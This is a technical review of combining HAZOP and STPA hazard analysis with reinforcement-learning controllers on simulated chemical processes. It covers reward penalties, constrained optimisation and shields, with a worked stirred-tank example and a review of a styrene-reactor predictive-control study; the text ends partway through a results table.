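# HAZOP and STPA studies of reinforcement-learning controllers on simulated chemical processes

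## HAZOP, STPA and learned controllers: what each is, and what has been published

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are structured methods for working out how a plant could become dangerous. Chemical companies have used HAZOP for decades. STPA is newer, and more common in aviation, defence and the car industry. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually on a simulation. Chemical engineers have been trying it on simulated reactors and other process equipment for roughly ten years.

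Combining hazard analysis with reinforcement learning seems an obvious step, because a controller that learns by trial and error needs rules about what it must never do, and a hazard analysis produces such rules. Researchers often just pick a limit, such as a maximum temperature, when they train the controller. A HAZOP or an STPA would give that limit a documented reason, and might reveal limits nobody had thought of.

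### How a HAZOP works

Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries laid the basis for HAZOP in 1963, according to lecture notes by Haugen and Rausand. The international standard IEC 61882 now describes the method. A team of process engineers, operators and other specialists works through the plant's drawings. The steps below broadly follow a University of Idaho textbook, and the example is a pipe that carries cooling water to the jacket around a reactor.

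1. Choose a node. The team divides the plant into nodes, each small enough to discuss as one thing. Here the node is the cooling-water pipe.
2. State the design intent, meaning what the node is there to do: supply water at a certain rate and temperature for as long as the reactor runs.
3. Combine a process quantity with a guideword. "Flow" and LESS give the deviation "less coolant flow".
4. Look for causes. A valve sticks half shut, or the pump wears out, or somebody leaves a blockage in the line after maintenance.
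5. Work out the consequences. The reactor warms up. If the reaction gives off heat and also speeds up as it warms, the heating can feed itself, which is thermal runaway.
6. List the safeguards already in place, such as a high-temperature alarm or an automatic shutdown, and judge whether they are good enough.
7. If they are not, record an action.

Then the team takes the next guideword, and carries on until it has run out of guidewords, quantities and nodes.

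*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven guidewords adapted from the standard. NO, MORE and LESS deal with amounts. REVERSE means the logical opposite of the intention, such as water flowing backwards. AS WELL AS means the node does its job and something else happens too, PART OF means it does only some of its job, and OTHER THAN means something quite different happens. EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER deal with timing and sequence.

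HAZOP results are hard to use in a controller for two reasons. First, a HAZOP grows quickly. Guiochet, who adapted the method to robots, crossed nine conditions with six guidewords and counted 54 possible deviations for a single task, helping a patient to stand up. Second, a HAZOP is qualitative. A worksheet row can record that low coolant flow may lead to a runaway without recording how low or for how long. A controller needs those numbers, so somebody has to supply them afterwards, using their own judgement in place of the HAZOP team's.

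### How STPA works

STPA starts from the observation that accidents can happen while every component works as designed. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software hardly ever breaks and instead causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a plant where that behaviour turns out to be unsafe. STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem, and the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) sets out its four steps.

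In the first step of STPA, the analysts name the losses, such as deaths or damage to the plant, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. A toxic release is a hazard even when the wind carries it away from people, because the engineers can control the plant but not the wind. The analysts then rewrite each hazard as a safety constraint, so "the plant releases toxic chemicals" becomes "the plant must not release toxic chemicals".

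The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and devices give commands, what they control, and what information comes back. For example, an operator sets a target temperature, an automatic controller moves a valve to reach it, and a thermometer reports the actual temperature to both the operator and the controller.

In the third step, the analysts go through the commands one at a time and look for four types of unsafe control action. A command is rarely unsafe in itself, so each entry has to state the context. The table uses an example from Leveson and Thomas, the automatic brake of an airliner, and restates each entry as a constraint, following the pattern in Thomas's *Introduction to STPA* (2020).

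| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No braking after landing, although the system is armed | Must brake after landing when armed |
| The controller gives the command | Braking during a normal takeoff | Must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Must start braking within a set number of seconds of touchdown |
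| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Must keep braking down to taxi speed |

Braking too weakly belongs to the second type, because the controller did give the command. This matters in chemical plants, where most commands are a matter of degree, such as opening a valve to 40%.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, in what are called loss scenarios. A sensor might give a wrong reading, so that the controller's picture of the process (its process model) no longer matches the plant, or the control algorithm might have a flaw even though the process model is right. Loss scenarios also cover correct commands that have no effect, for example because a valve has jammed.

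A HAZOP starts from a deviation in a physical quantity, while STPA starts from a command. That difference doesn't establish that STPA finds more, as Leveson argues it does. The comparison she rates highest comes from a real fertiliser plant.

### Reinforcement learning, and why a hazard team cannot read the result

At each moment the process is in some state, which for a reactor might be its temperature and the concentration of the reactant. The agent, the controller being trained, picks an action, such as a coolant flow. The process then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is high when the process behaves as the designer wanted. The policy is the rule that links states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per run.

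Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give a toy example with a few levels of temperature and concentration. From medium temperature, the action "high coolant" leads to low temperature nine times out of ten. The tenth time, a disturbance leaves the temperature where it was. In general the next state is

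x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

where x is the state, u the action and d whatever the controller does not choose, such as a change in the feed. The agent does not need to know f. It can learn from the outcomes of its own actions, and since some of the actions it tries along the way will be bad ones, nobody is keen to start the training on a real reactor.

In a toy example, the policy fits in a small table. A distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, and the policy for controlling it is normally a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands of fitted numbers or far more.

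A hazard team can read ordinary control logic. Given the rule "If the reactor goes above 95 °C, open the coolant valve fully", the team can discuss what happens if the thermometer is wrong, or whether the threshold should be 90 °C. A neural policy contains no such rule. Any such behaviour comes from all the network's fitted numbers together, and the same numbers produce everything else the network does. The team can feed in states and look at the resulting actions, but sensible actions in many tested states do not guarantee a sensible action in the next one.

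This hampers some parts of a hazard analysis more than others. The first three steps of STPA still work fairly well because they treat the controller as a box that issues commands. An analyst can see that shutting off the coolant to a hot reactor is unsafe without knowing how the controller works. The fourth step is harder because a loss scenario has to explain why the controller would give the unsafe command, and a trained network has no written algorithm to check for flaws and no labelled process model to compare with the plant. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, similarly says that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation for a trained neural policy. A HAZOP team would have a related problem with the design intent, since a reward function describes only what the designer wants on average.

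One response is to learn something simpler than a neural network. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, keep an operating recipe with a fixed structure and use reinforcement learning only to tune its parameters and the underlying linear controllers. On a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor, this approach performed nearly as well as optimal controllers, and an engineer can still read the recipe. Most of the research instead restricts what an unreadable policy may do.

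### Three ways to put a constraint into a learned controller

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) sort the methods into three families: changing the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions while the controller runs.

A reward penalty belongs to the first family. The designer subtracts an amount from the reward whenever the agent breaks the constraint:

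r′ = r − λc

Here r is the ordinary reward, c measures the violation (1 or 0, say, or the number of degrees above a limit) and λ is a weight that the designer picks. The penalty takes one line of code, which explains much of its appeal. Its weakness is that the agent will accept violations if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Suppose that running a reactor hot yields 5 extra units of reward per batch, but breaks the temperature limit in one batch out of a hundred, at a penalty of 100. The expected penalty per batch is 1 and the gain is 5, so the best policy by this measure is to run hot. A larger λ would fix this case, but the designer has to know that it needs fixing, and too large a λ can make the agent so cautious that the reactor produces very little. Koenighofer and colleagues add that penalties guarantee nothing even after training, when the agent only does what it has learned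 to be best.

Constrained optimisation keeps the reward and the violations in separate accounts:

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many runs, and d is the limit on violations. The designer now sets this limit instead of the weight. A common technique adjusts λ automatically during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. This removes some guesswork, but the constraint still holds only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider typically insufficient for most engineering systems. Depending on how the designer measures c, ninety-nine batches without a violation and one explosion can have the same average as a hundred slight overshoots.

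A stricter version requires the state to stay within its limits with probability at least 1 − δ at each time step. If δ is 0.01, a policy can meet this requirement and still spend an average of ten steps outside the limits in a 1,000-step run.

A shield checks the agent's actions without changing the reward. A post-shield sits between the agent and the plant and replaces any action it classes as unsafe. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Pre-shields are simple to add if the learning algorithm can accept a list of forbidden actions, and awkward otherwise. Post-shields are easier to add but can distort training, because the reward may be credited to the agent's proposed action, which was never carried out. Crediting the reward to the replacement action fixes this.

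To build a shield, engineers need a model of the process and a list of unsafe states. They add to the list every state from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance could push the process into a listed state at the next step. They repeat this until the list stops growing. The shield then allows only actions that keep the process off the list whatever the disturbance. On a reactor, such a shield has to act well below the temperature limit, while there is still enough cooling to reverse the temperature rise.

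When no action is completely safe, a probabilistic shield allows an action if the lowest achievable risk of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps afterwards stays below a threshold. Koenighofer and colleagues show with a small example that the total risk can still exceed the threshold, because the shield assesses each step separately and an agent can take the same permitted risk repeatedly.

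The shield is the only one of these methods that comes with a proof, and the proof applies only to the model. The techniques that Koenighofer and colleagues describe mostly assume a finite number of states and discrete time steps. Temperature and concentration vary continuously, so someone has to divide them into ranges or find another approximation. If the model has the wrong heat of reaction, the shield will be wrong too, even though it has been proved correct for the model.

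All of this assumes that the constraint has already been defined. A hazard analysis is the natural source for the violation measure c, the budget d and the list of unsafe states.

### Four tests, and the result of a search

A study that joined everything up would pass four tests.

1. It contains a formal hazard analysis, meaning a HAZOP, an STPA or a recognisable part of one, with the deviations or unsafe control actions written down. A temperature limit that the researchers chose for themselves does not count.
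2. It has a learned controller. A trained policy chooses the actions, and does not merely advise a person who chooses them.
3. It runs on a simulated chemical process, such as a reactor or a distillation column.
4. The constraints come from the analysis. A reader can trace the penalty, limit or shield back to an entry in the hazard study.

The fourth does not follow from the others. A team could carry out a good HAZOP and then train the controller against limits from a textbook rather than limits from the study.

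A search of arXiv and the general web on 6 December 2026 found no study that passes all four. The search combined HAZOP and STPA with reinforcement learning on stirred tanks, distillation columns and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a whole chemical plant. It also covered *Process Safety and Environmental Protection* and the *Journal of Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* by name, but not *Computers and Chemical Engineering* or the proceedings of ESREL, the European safety and reliability conference. The search also stopped early, and web indexes run some months behind, so it may have missed a qualifying study.

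Searching is difficult partly because a much larger literature uses nearly the same words for AI that helps people write HAZOPs. Elhosary and Moselhi (2024), in *Automation for HAZOP study*, review a decade of it. A more recent review, *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), finds that most implementations are still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots, and recommends using them to support experts, not replace them. In *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes* (2024), a network trained on simulations of a styrene polymerisation plant helps the HAZOP team see the consequences of almost any combination of faults, but does not run the plant. *AI-Powered Safety*, a trade-press article, describes a Schneider Electric patent that uses reinforcement learning, in which one agent alters conditions such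 as pressure to provoke failures and a second tests alarms and shutdowns against them. None of this work could pass the four tests, because it uses AI as a tool for the analyst rather than analysing the AI itself.

Some other results fall just outside the scope. At ESREL in 2023, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues presented *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support*, which uses reinforcement learning to advise control-room operators on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The operators still make the decisions, so it fails the second test. *Integration of resilience engineering and reinforcement learning in chemical process safety* (2024) appeared in one of the two journals the search covered by name, but it starts from resilience (roughly, a plant's capacity to absorb a disturbance and recover) rather than from a HAZOP or an STPA.

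The closest match in method is a study by Hobbs (2022) and six co-authors of a neural-network autopilot, trained by deep reinforcement learning, that flies an unmanned aircraft in formation with a piloted one. They first identified the accidents, hazards and safety constraints, then applied STPA to the ground station, the lead aircraft and the unmanned wingman, including the wingman's internal parts, to find the unsafe control actions. A separate run-time assurance system, which does much the same job as a shield, prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The same analysis of a reactor would be the missing study, but the change of system is significant because a reactor in the early stages of a runaway may have no safe action left, whereas an aircraft on a collision course can usually turn away.

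The studies on simulated reactors have the opposite gap. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, start from a set of states that the process can always be kept inside with the right control action. They use this set to design the reward, choose the starting states for training and reset runs. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, study a stirred-tank reactor for an exothermic (heat-releasing) polymerisation. They train the controller on recorded data, which avoids experiments on the plant, and correct its actions. In both studies, and in Brandner and Lucia's, the researchers set the safety limits.

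Marques and Alvarez (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*, take a constraint from a HAZOP and build it into model predictive control. This method repeatedly optimises the next actions using an explicit model of the plant, so nothing in their controller is learned.

The table also includes four cases from outside the chemical industry: a ship's heating and ventilation system with a shield derived from STPA, railway platform doors and a landing drone whose training uses unsafe control actions, and an underwater vehicle whose learned parts went through a HAZOP-like analysis. The drone is the test case in *RL-STPA*.

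| Case | Formal hazard analysis | Learned controller | Simulated chemical process | Constraints from the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes* | HAZOP | No | Yes | No |
| Marques and Alvarez | HAZOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ship heating and ventilation | STPA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Platform doors | STPA | Yes | No | Yes |
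| Landing drone, *RL-STPA* | STPA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Formation flight, Hobbs | STPA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Underwater vehicle | HAZOP-like | In part | No | No |
| Bo and colleagues | None reported | Yes | Yes | No |
| Durkin and colleagues | None reported | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brandner and Lucia | None reported | Yes, as a tuned recipe | Yes | No |
| Fertiliser plant, described by Leveson | HAZOP and STPA | No | No, a real plant | No |

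## A worked example: from a hazard table to a penalty and a shield on a stirred-tank reactor

The search found no study that covers every step, so this section uses an invented example. The hazard table below comes from a teaching exercise, and the reactor comes from a textbook.

### Two valves and ten unsafe control actions

Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, gives students the example of a reactor with two valves, one for a toxic catalyst and one for cooling water. The reaction produces heat and pressure. The losses are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss, and the hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product. An operator starts and stops the process, and a computer opens and closes the valves.

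The exercise yields ten unsafe control actions for the release hazard. Each cell gives the context in which the command, or its absence, is unsafe.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | Catalyst valve is open | – | More than X seconds after the catalyst valve opens | Catalyst valve is open |
| Close water valve | – | Catalyst valve is open | Before the catalyst valve closes | – |
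| Open catalyst valve | – | Water valve is not open | More than X seconds before the water valve opens | – |
| Close catalyst valve | Water valve is closed | – | More than X seconds after the water valve closes | Water valve is closed |

Each entry then becomes a constraint, such as "the computer must open the water valve within X seconds of the catalyst valve opening". Nearly all of these constraints express the same rule, that catalyst must not flow without water. A programmer could write most of the shield in a few lines, because each valve is either open or closed and the shield only has to block certain combinations.

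The other hazard needs its own table, because a controller that never opened the catalyst valve would satisfy all ten constraints but make no product.

X is harder. The exercise leaves it blank, and to fill it in somebody has to work out how fast the reactor heats up.

### The reactor and its equations

The tank holds 100 litres. Feed containing reactant A flows in at 100 litres a minute, and the mixture flows out at the same rate. The reaction turns A into a product and gives off heat, which a coolant carries away. According to *CSTR system*, an online course notebook from Dynamics and Control, the parameter values come from Table 2.3 of *Process Dynamics and Control*, the textbook by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle.

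Two balances describe the tank, one for the concentration c of A (in mol/L) and one for the temperature T (in kelvin):

dc/dt = (q/V)(c_f − c) − kc

dT/dt = (q/V)(T_f − T) + (H/ρC)kc + (UA/VρC)(T_c − T)

Here q is the feed rate and V the volume. The feed has concentration c_f = 1 mol/L and temperature T_f = 350 K. H is the heat of reaction, 50,000 J/mol. ρC is the heat needed to warm a litre by one degree, 239 J. UA measures how easily heat passes to the coolant, 50,000 J/min per degree, and T_c is the coolant temperature, which the controller sets. The reaction rate constant k depends steeply on temperature:

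k = 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × exp(−8750/T) per minute

With the numbers put in, the balances become

dc/dt = 1 − c − kc

dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209.2kc + 2.092(T_c − T)

The textbook's operating point is 350 K (77 °C) and 0.5 mol/L, with coolant at 300 K. At 350 K, k is almost exactly 1 per minute, so the reaction uses up 0.5 mol/L of A each minute, which the flow through the tank replaces. The reaction heats the tank by 209.2 × 0.5 = 104.6 K a minute, and the coolant cools it by 2.092 × 50 = 104.6 K a minute. Both balances are zero to within rounding.

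The operating point is unstable, though. Linearising the equations around it shows that a small deviation doubles about every 15 seconds if the coolant temperature stays fixed, so the controller has to keep correcting.

### One HAZOP row

The temperature limit of 390 K and the minimum coolant temperature of 280 K are assumptions made for this example. A HAZOP row for this tank might read as follows, using the column headings of a teaching chart from SafeChE (2021), a University of Michigan site on process safety.

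| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS cooling | Coolant too warm, pump or power failure, half-shut valve, dirt on the heat-transfer surface | Reactor warms, reaction speeds up, thermal runaway | High-temperature alarm, automatic shutdown, relief valve |

Cooling failure is the most frequent cause of runaway, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws on 90 accidents. The bulletin explains that cooling falls behind as the reactor gets hotter because heat removal rises linearly with temperature while heat production rises exponentially.

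The matching unsafe control action is "the controller does not lower the coolant temperature when the reactor is hot and still holds a lot of unreacted A". A programmer would probably derive the constraint "the reactor temperature must stay below 390 K" from it.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Suppose that a disturbance has taken the reactor to 360 K with the concentration still at 0.5 mol/L. The shield looks 0.1 minutes (6 seconds) ahead and allows any action that keeps the forecast below 390 K. Even with the coolant at its 280 K minimum, the temperature is rising:

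dT/dt = −10 + 209.5 − 167.4 ≈ 32 K per minute

Integrating both equations in small time steps, with the coolant at 280 K throughout, gives this run:

| Time | Temperature | Forecast for 6 seconds later | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 360 K | 364 K | Allows |
| 6 s | 364 K | 373 K | Allows |
| 12 s | 373 K | 408 K | Blocks, but no colder coolant exists |
| 16 s | 390 K | – | Limit crossed |

The temperature peaks near 428 K a few seconds later, when most of the reactant is gone. Although the forecasts in the table are accurate, the shield first rejects a state only 4 seconds before the temperature reaches the limit. A cruder shield that extended the current slope linearly would forecast 387 K at the 12-second mark and allow that state too.

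A longer look-ahead alone does not fix this. With a 30-second forecast at 360 K, the shield would predict the violation but have no alternative to the agent's action. It has to intervene at a lower temperature.

The glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) defines a nearby threshold, the "temperature of no return", as the point where a reaction produces heat as fast as the maximum available cooling can remove it. For this tank at 0.5 mol/L, counting the cooler feed as part of the cooling, that is about 356.7 K. Slightly above it the reactor can still recover, because the reaction uses up its reactant. Starting from 358.5 K under full cooling, the temperature climbs to about 366 K and then falls. Starting from 359 K, it passes 390 K in about 25 seconds. Full cooling therefore has to start while the temperature is still more than 30 K below the limit in the constraint.

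Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does, such as when a car has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. A working shield for the tank would simulate the proposed action for one step, followed by full cooling, and allow the action only if the temperature stayed below 390 K throughout. This check is a rough version of the growing list of unsafe states that underlies the shields described earlier. Researchers have computed such sets for this tank. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, use identical parameters but let the coolant go no lower than 285 K. With that minimum, the temperature at 360 K would rise by about 43 K a minute instead of 32.

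How often the controller acts also matters. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a set of benchmark simulations for process control, uses the same two equations and lets the controller act 60 times in 25 minutes, or once every 25 seconds. The whole run in the table would fit between two of those actions.

### How large a penalty has to be

The simpler option is a reward penalty for passing 390 K. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) poses the general question of which penalties make the best policy under the penalised reward also the best policy that obeys the constraint.

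Running this tank hotter is both more profitable and more dangerous. *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor*, a course page on the same textbook example, points out that a plant would want to run hot because most of the feed turns into product at high temperatures. In the earlier trade-off, running hot earned 5 extra units of reward. If the violation is instead a rare runaway, with a 0.2% chance per episode and a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty is only 2, so running hot still gives a higher expected reward.

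To deter the agent, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the probability of a runaway, here 5/0.002 = 2,500. If the true chance of a runaway were 0.05%, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000. The designer therefore needs the probability, which a HAZOP does not supply. Bagajewicz tells students in *HAZOP Studies* that the method finds hazards whether their probability is high or very low, and that it does not address risk.

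Even a large enough penalty may not affect what the agent learns for a long time. If the chance of a runaway is 0.2% per episode, there is an 82% chance that none occurs in the first 100 episodes. Until one does, it makes no difference whether the penalty is 2,500 or 2.5 million to an agent that learns only from its own experience.

A penalty can also fail when a violation ends the episode, because the agent then stops accumulating negative rewards. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a small example in which every ordinary step has a reward of -1 and the agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. If the reward for entering the unsafe state is also -1, the best policy is to go straight there. The penalty must exceed 2 for the goal to be the better choice. Process-control rewards are often never positive either, since a common choice is minus the squared distance from the target. Bloor and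 colleagues use such a reward in PC-Gym and avoid this problem by letting the episode continue after a violation.

Thomas and colleagues do derive a penalty that is always large enough, for a process without randomness. After a violation, the agent receives −C at every step for ever. The best an unsafe action can earn is the maximum reward r_max for H steps, where H is the longest possible delay between an irrecoverable state and the violation, followed by −C from then on. The worst a safe action can lead to is the minimum reward r_min for ever. Comparing the two gives

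C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10 steps and about 1.73 if H is 100. A slow runaway needs a larger penalty than a fast one because the agent discounts it more. The guarantee does not cover the 0.2% example, where the same action sometimes leads to a runaway and usually does not.

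Penalties work well when violations are frequent and mild. Bloor and colleagues trained two agents on the PC-Gym tank with temperature limits of 321 K and 327 K, one with a penalty and one without. The measured probability of violation was 0.0727 without the penalty and 0.0003 with it. Their formula counts whole episodes, but 0.0003 is too small to come from the 50 episodes in their comparison plot. The results fit 218 violations and 1 violation in 3,000 time steps. Either way, the agent without the penalty overshot often, so an agent in training had many violations to learn from, which it would not have if the hazard were a rare runaway.

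### What the translation loses

"Below 390 K" leaves out much of what was in the HAZOP row and the unsafe control action it came from, starting with the causes. The shield relies on switching to 280 K coolant, which it cannot do when the deviation is LESS cooling. If dirt halves the heat transfer, the temperature rises by about 31 K a minute from the normal operating point of 350 K, even with the coldest coolant. A faulty thermometer is just as damaging. If the sensor reads 2 K low, a shield designed to step in at 358 K steps in at 360 K, which is too late. In STPA these would be loss scenarios, and an analyst would ask for a second thermometer or a flow alarm, neither of which a change to the reward can provide.

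A bare temperature limit also omits the deadlines, given as X seconds in Thomas's valve constraints. Reactor engineers use a similar quantity when they size emergency cooling. The *Technical Process Safety Seminar* from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) calls it the time of no return, after which restoring the cooling cannot save the reactor.

The words "still holds a lot of unreacted A" are also missing, and they matter as much as the temperature. In a simulation in *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor*, the tank starts full of fresh feed at 1 mol/L, with coolant at 290 K. It runs away if it starts at 342 K but not at 341 K. Both are below the normal operating temperature, so no single temperature limit separates safe states from unsafe ones. If a reactor gets too cold, the reaction slows, unreacted material builds up, and a later rise in temperature can make it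 all react at once. AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* describes an accident in which a batch reactor exploded and threw its top about 150 metres. An agent with only an upper temperature limit might learn to overcool the reactor, since that keeps it furthest from the penalty.

A designer could repair that omission because concentration is a variable in the equations, but other hazards have no corresponding variable. Bagajewicz lists agitation as a HAZOP parameter, and the European Commission names mixer failure as a cause of runaway because it lets hot spots form. The two balances assume perfect mixing, so the simulated tank cannot have a hot spot. They also leave out pressure, which is what bursts a vessel.

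The hardest case is a reaction missing from the model. Willey (2021) describes an accident at T2 Laboratories on 19 December 2007, when an operator could not start the cooling water on a reactor at 455 K. The intended reaction kept heating the mixture until it set off a second, previously unknown reaction, in which sodium catalysed the breakdown of the solvent. The equations above include only one reaction, so a shield computed from them would not account for a second.

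## HAZOP deviations simulated on a styrene reactor and built into a predictive controller

A HAZOP worksheet gives no numbers for a deviation such as "less coolant flow", and the worked example used assumed ones. An analyst can instead simulate the deviation by choosing a size and duration, say 17% less flow for ten hours, and running a model of the plant with that change. The simulated outcome replaces the team's estimate.

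Marques and Alvarez simulated HAZOP deviations on a styrene reactor and turned the outcomes into a constraint for its controller, which uses model predictive control (MPC) rather than a learned policy. This is the only case the search found where a HAZOP finding was built into the controller of a simulated chemical process.

### A controller that made a small deviation dangerous

The method is easier to see on a simpler reactor. Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2018), in *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study*, simulated a 2,000-litre tank in which propylene oxide reacts with water to make propylene glycol. The tank normally runs at 86 °C. At 97 °C a large part of the mixture would evaporate, so they treat that temperature as the safety limit. An automatic controller adjusts the flow of cooling water:

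coolant flow = normal flow + k·e + (k/τ)∫e dt

Here e is the temperature minus 86 °C. The k·e term responds to the present error, and the integral grows while an error lasts. This is proportional-integral (PI) control, a form of the PID control found in most plants. The settings were k = 0.2 and τ = 12.5.

Danko and colleagues ran every deviation twice, once with a constant coolant flow and once with the controller on. With only the second run, an analyst could not tell whether a bad outcome came from the disturbance or from the controller's reaction to it. All the deviations were changes in the flow of propylene oxide, in four sizes at which the reactor's stability changes. The risk scores in the table combine likelihood with the size of the loss and come from a follow-up by Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2019), *Use of LOPA and HAZOP Concepts for Complex Automated Hazard Identification*.

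| Change in propylene oxide flow | Constant coolant flow | With the controller | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | No serious consequence | Returns to 86 °C | 3 |
| +66% | Temperature oscillates | Returns to 86 °C | 3 |
| +120% | Settles at a lower temperature | Oscillates for a short time | 6 |
| −17% | No lasting oscillation | Oscillates irreversibly, with a risk of overpressure | 24 |

The smallest change has by far the worst score. It is also the most likely, since an ordinary pump failure can cause it. A team that tested only large deviations, or assumed the controller could only help, would have missed it.

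The 2019 study explains the oscillation with a map whose axes are the flows of propylene oxide and coolant. Its regions show where the reactor would settle, oscillate or have no stable state if both flows stayed constant. A feed deviation moves the reactor along the propylene oxide axis. The controller then changes the coolant flow to bring the reactor back to 86 °C, which moves it along the coolant axis and can take it from a stable region into an oscillating one.

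The map is limited because a controller that corrects quickly enough can hold a reactor at a point that would be unstable under constant flows. The textbook tank in the worked example depends on such control. Danko and colleagues tested one controller with one pair of settings, and other settings might have removed the oscillation. They left simulations of operator error and of simultaneous changes in several quantities to future work.

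In *Implementation of Dynamic Simulation to Study the Deviation Consequences*, Murillo, Olivier-Maget and Gabas (2019) simulate how deviations spread through a whole cumene plant with a reactor, four heat exchangers, two pumps and three distillation columns.

The HAZOP table in the 2019 study lists a different cooling system and an "advanced control strategy" as recommendations for the 17% drop. Model predictive control (MPC) is the best-known strategy of that kind.

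### The styrene reactor and its three deviations

Styrene is the raw material of polystyrene. In the reactor, a compound called an initiator breaks up and starts chains, and styrene molecules join them, giving off heat. The tank holds 3,000 litres and is cooled by a jacket of flowing coolant. Each hour it receives 378 litres of styrene, 459 litres of benzene as a solvent and 108 litres of initiator solution. The reference temperature is 323.5 K, about 50 °C. At these flows the contents take just over three hours to pass through, compared with one minute in the worked example, so trouble develops over hours rather than seconds.

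Marques and Alvarez took the model from *Optimization and control of a continuous polymerization reactor* (Alvarez and Odloak, 2012), which describes it as a widely used benchmark for process control. *A Dual Mode MPC Scheme for Nonlinear Processes* (Gutiérrez, Odloak and colleagues, 2008) gives the equations for what appears to be the same reactor. There are four balances, for the initiator, styrene, reactor temperature and jacket temperature.

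The HAZOP is a small one. It has three deviations, all with the guideword "higher":

- the feed is too warm (334 K instead of 330 K)
- the feed contains too much initiator (0.658 mol/L instead of 0.589, though the paper also gives the higher value as 0.689)
- the coolant arrives too warm (301 K instead of 295 K).

In simulation, all three deviations heated the reactor. The worksheet then gives the same consequences for each: the temperature rises, the reaction speeds up, the jacket warms, the polymer's viscosity falls, and thermal runaway may follow. It lists no causes, because Marques and Alvarez wanted a constraint on the state of the process, regardless of what had disturbed it.

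The list does not include a loss of coolant flow. That would have been a harder test, because the controller can adjust only the flows of coolant and initiator.

### The constraint and where it sits

The HAZOP's recommendation is a single formula, a safety index S that must stay below a threshold:

S = 200(T/323.5)² + 100(T_c/305.2)² + 25(η/3.89)² ≤ 320

T is the reactor temperature, T_c the jacket temperature and η the viscosity, each divided by its reference value. Reactor temperature has the largest weight because it matters most for a runaway. The simulations showed which variables belong in the formula, but Marques and Alvarez say that they set the weights and the threshold empirically, so those values still depend on their judgement.

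The control system has three layers. About once an hour, an optimiser searches a steady-state model of the reactor for the most profitable operating point. A second layer turns the result into targets that the reactor can reach. Every few minutes, the MPC layer adjusts the two flows to approach those targets, using a simpler linear model. This MPC is "infinite-horizon", meaning that it counts predicted errors over all future time, which makes it provably stable if the linear model is right. Its output zones are 323.5 to 326 K for temperature and 3.5 to 4.15 for viscosity.

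The safety constraint is in the hourly optimiser. The MPC layer never checks S, so the constraint affects where the reactor should settle but not the path it takes to get there. *Distributed Safeness Index-Based Predictive Control for Enhanced Process Operational Safety* puts such an index inside the MPC itself, and its controller provably brings the process back below the threshold whenever it goes above it.

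### What happened in the three runs

In each run the failure strikes after 110 hours of steady operation.

| Deviation | Temperature without the controller | Temperature with controller and constraint | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer feed | About 331.5 K | 321 K | Less initiator, more coolant |
| More initiator in the feed | Not given | 322.5 K, up from 321.4 K | More initiator solution, more coolant |
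| Warmer coolant | About 331 K | 323.5 K | Both flows cut to their minimum |

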